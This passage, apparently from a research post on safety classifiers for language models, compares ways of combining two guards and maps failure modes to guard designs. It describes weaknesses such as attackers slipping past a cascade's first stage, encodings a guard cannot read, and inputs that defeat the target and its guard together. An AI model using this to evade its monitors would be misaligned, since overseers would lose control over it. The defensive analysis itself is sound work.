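An operator can use both kinds of guard, as Constitutional Classifiers++ (Cunningham et al.) does. How the operator connects the two guards matters as much as which ones it chooses. Suppose each guard misses 10% of harmful prompts and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones.

| Rule | Correlation of errors | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block if either guard flags the text | 0 | 1% | 2% |
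| Block if either guard flags the text | 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| Block only if both flag it | 0 | 19% | 0.01% |
| Block only if both flag it | 0.5 | 14.5% | 0.5% |

Independent errors help prevent misses only under the first rule. A simple cascade follows the second rule, so its low-compute guard needs a low threshold to limit misses. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker who gets past this guard never faces the stronger one.

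Kramár and colleagues used a more flexible rule, in which their probe allowed prompts with very low scores, blocked those with very high scores and sent the rest to a Gemini model. When that model was Flash, the combination had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, while using Flash for about 8% of prompts. The margins of error overlap, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the reduction in Flash use.

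Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also found that two stages could slightly outperform the strongest guard alone, which they attribute to uncorrelated errors. In that experiment, the probe and the final guard were based on the same large Claude model. Classifiers built from the same model can evidently make different mistakes when they are trained and used differently.

None of these systems fully tests the proposal to combine a guard that shares the target's weights with an independent one. The separate guards at Anthropic were Claude models, and those at Google were Gemini models, so they may have shared training data with the target and may tend to classify inputs in similar ways. A clearer test would add a guard from another developer, keep the total false-alarm rate fixed, and count how many of the existing guards' misses the new guard caught.

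### Which design answers which failure

| Failure | Design that addresses it | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The guard can't read a language or encoding that the target understands | Target as judge, adapter, output layer or probe | The trained part may not have learned to use the target's reading |
| The guard lacks part of the conversation | Output layer or probe | A poor method of combining scores can lose a short harmful passage |
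| Software changes the text before the target receives it | Output layer or probe, because both work on the final text | Other programs may still reinterpret the target's tool calls |
| The guard understands the text but misjudges it | None by sharing alone; better labels, a clearer policy or a differently trained second guard can help | Strong models often make similar mistakes |
| One input defeats the target and its guard together | Unrelated guard | It helps only if it can read the input and its errors really differ |
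| Someone has tampered with the target | Separate guard that the attacker could not alter | It may not know an encoding that the target has learned |
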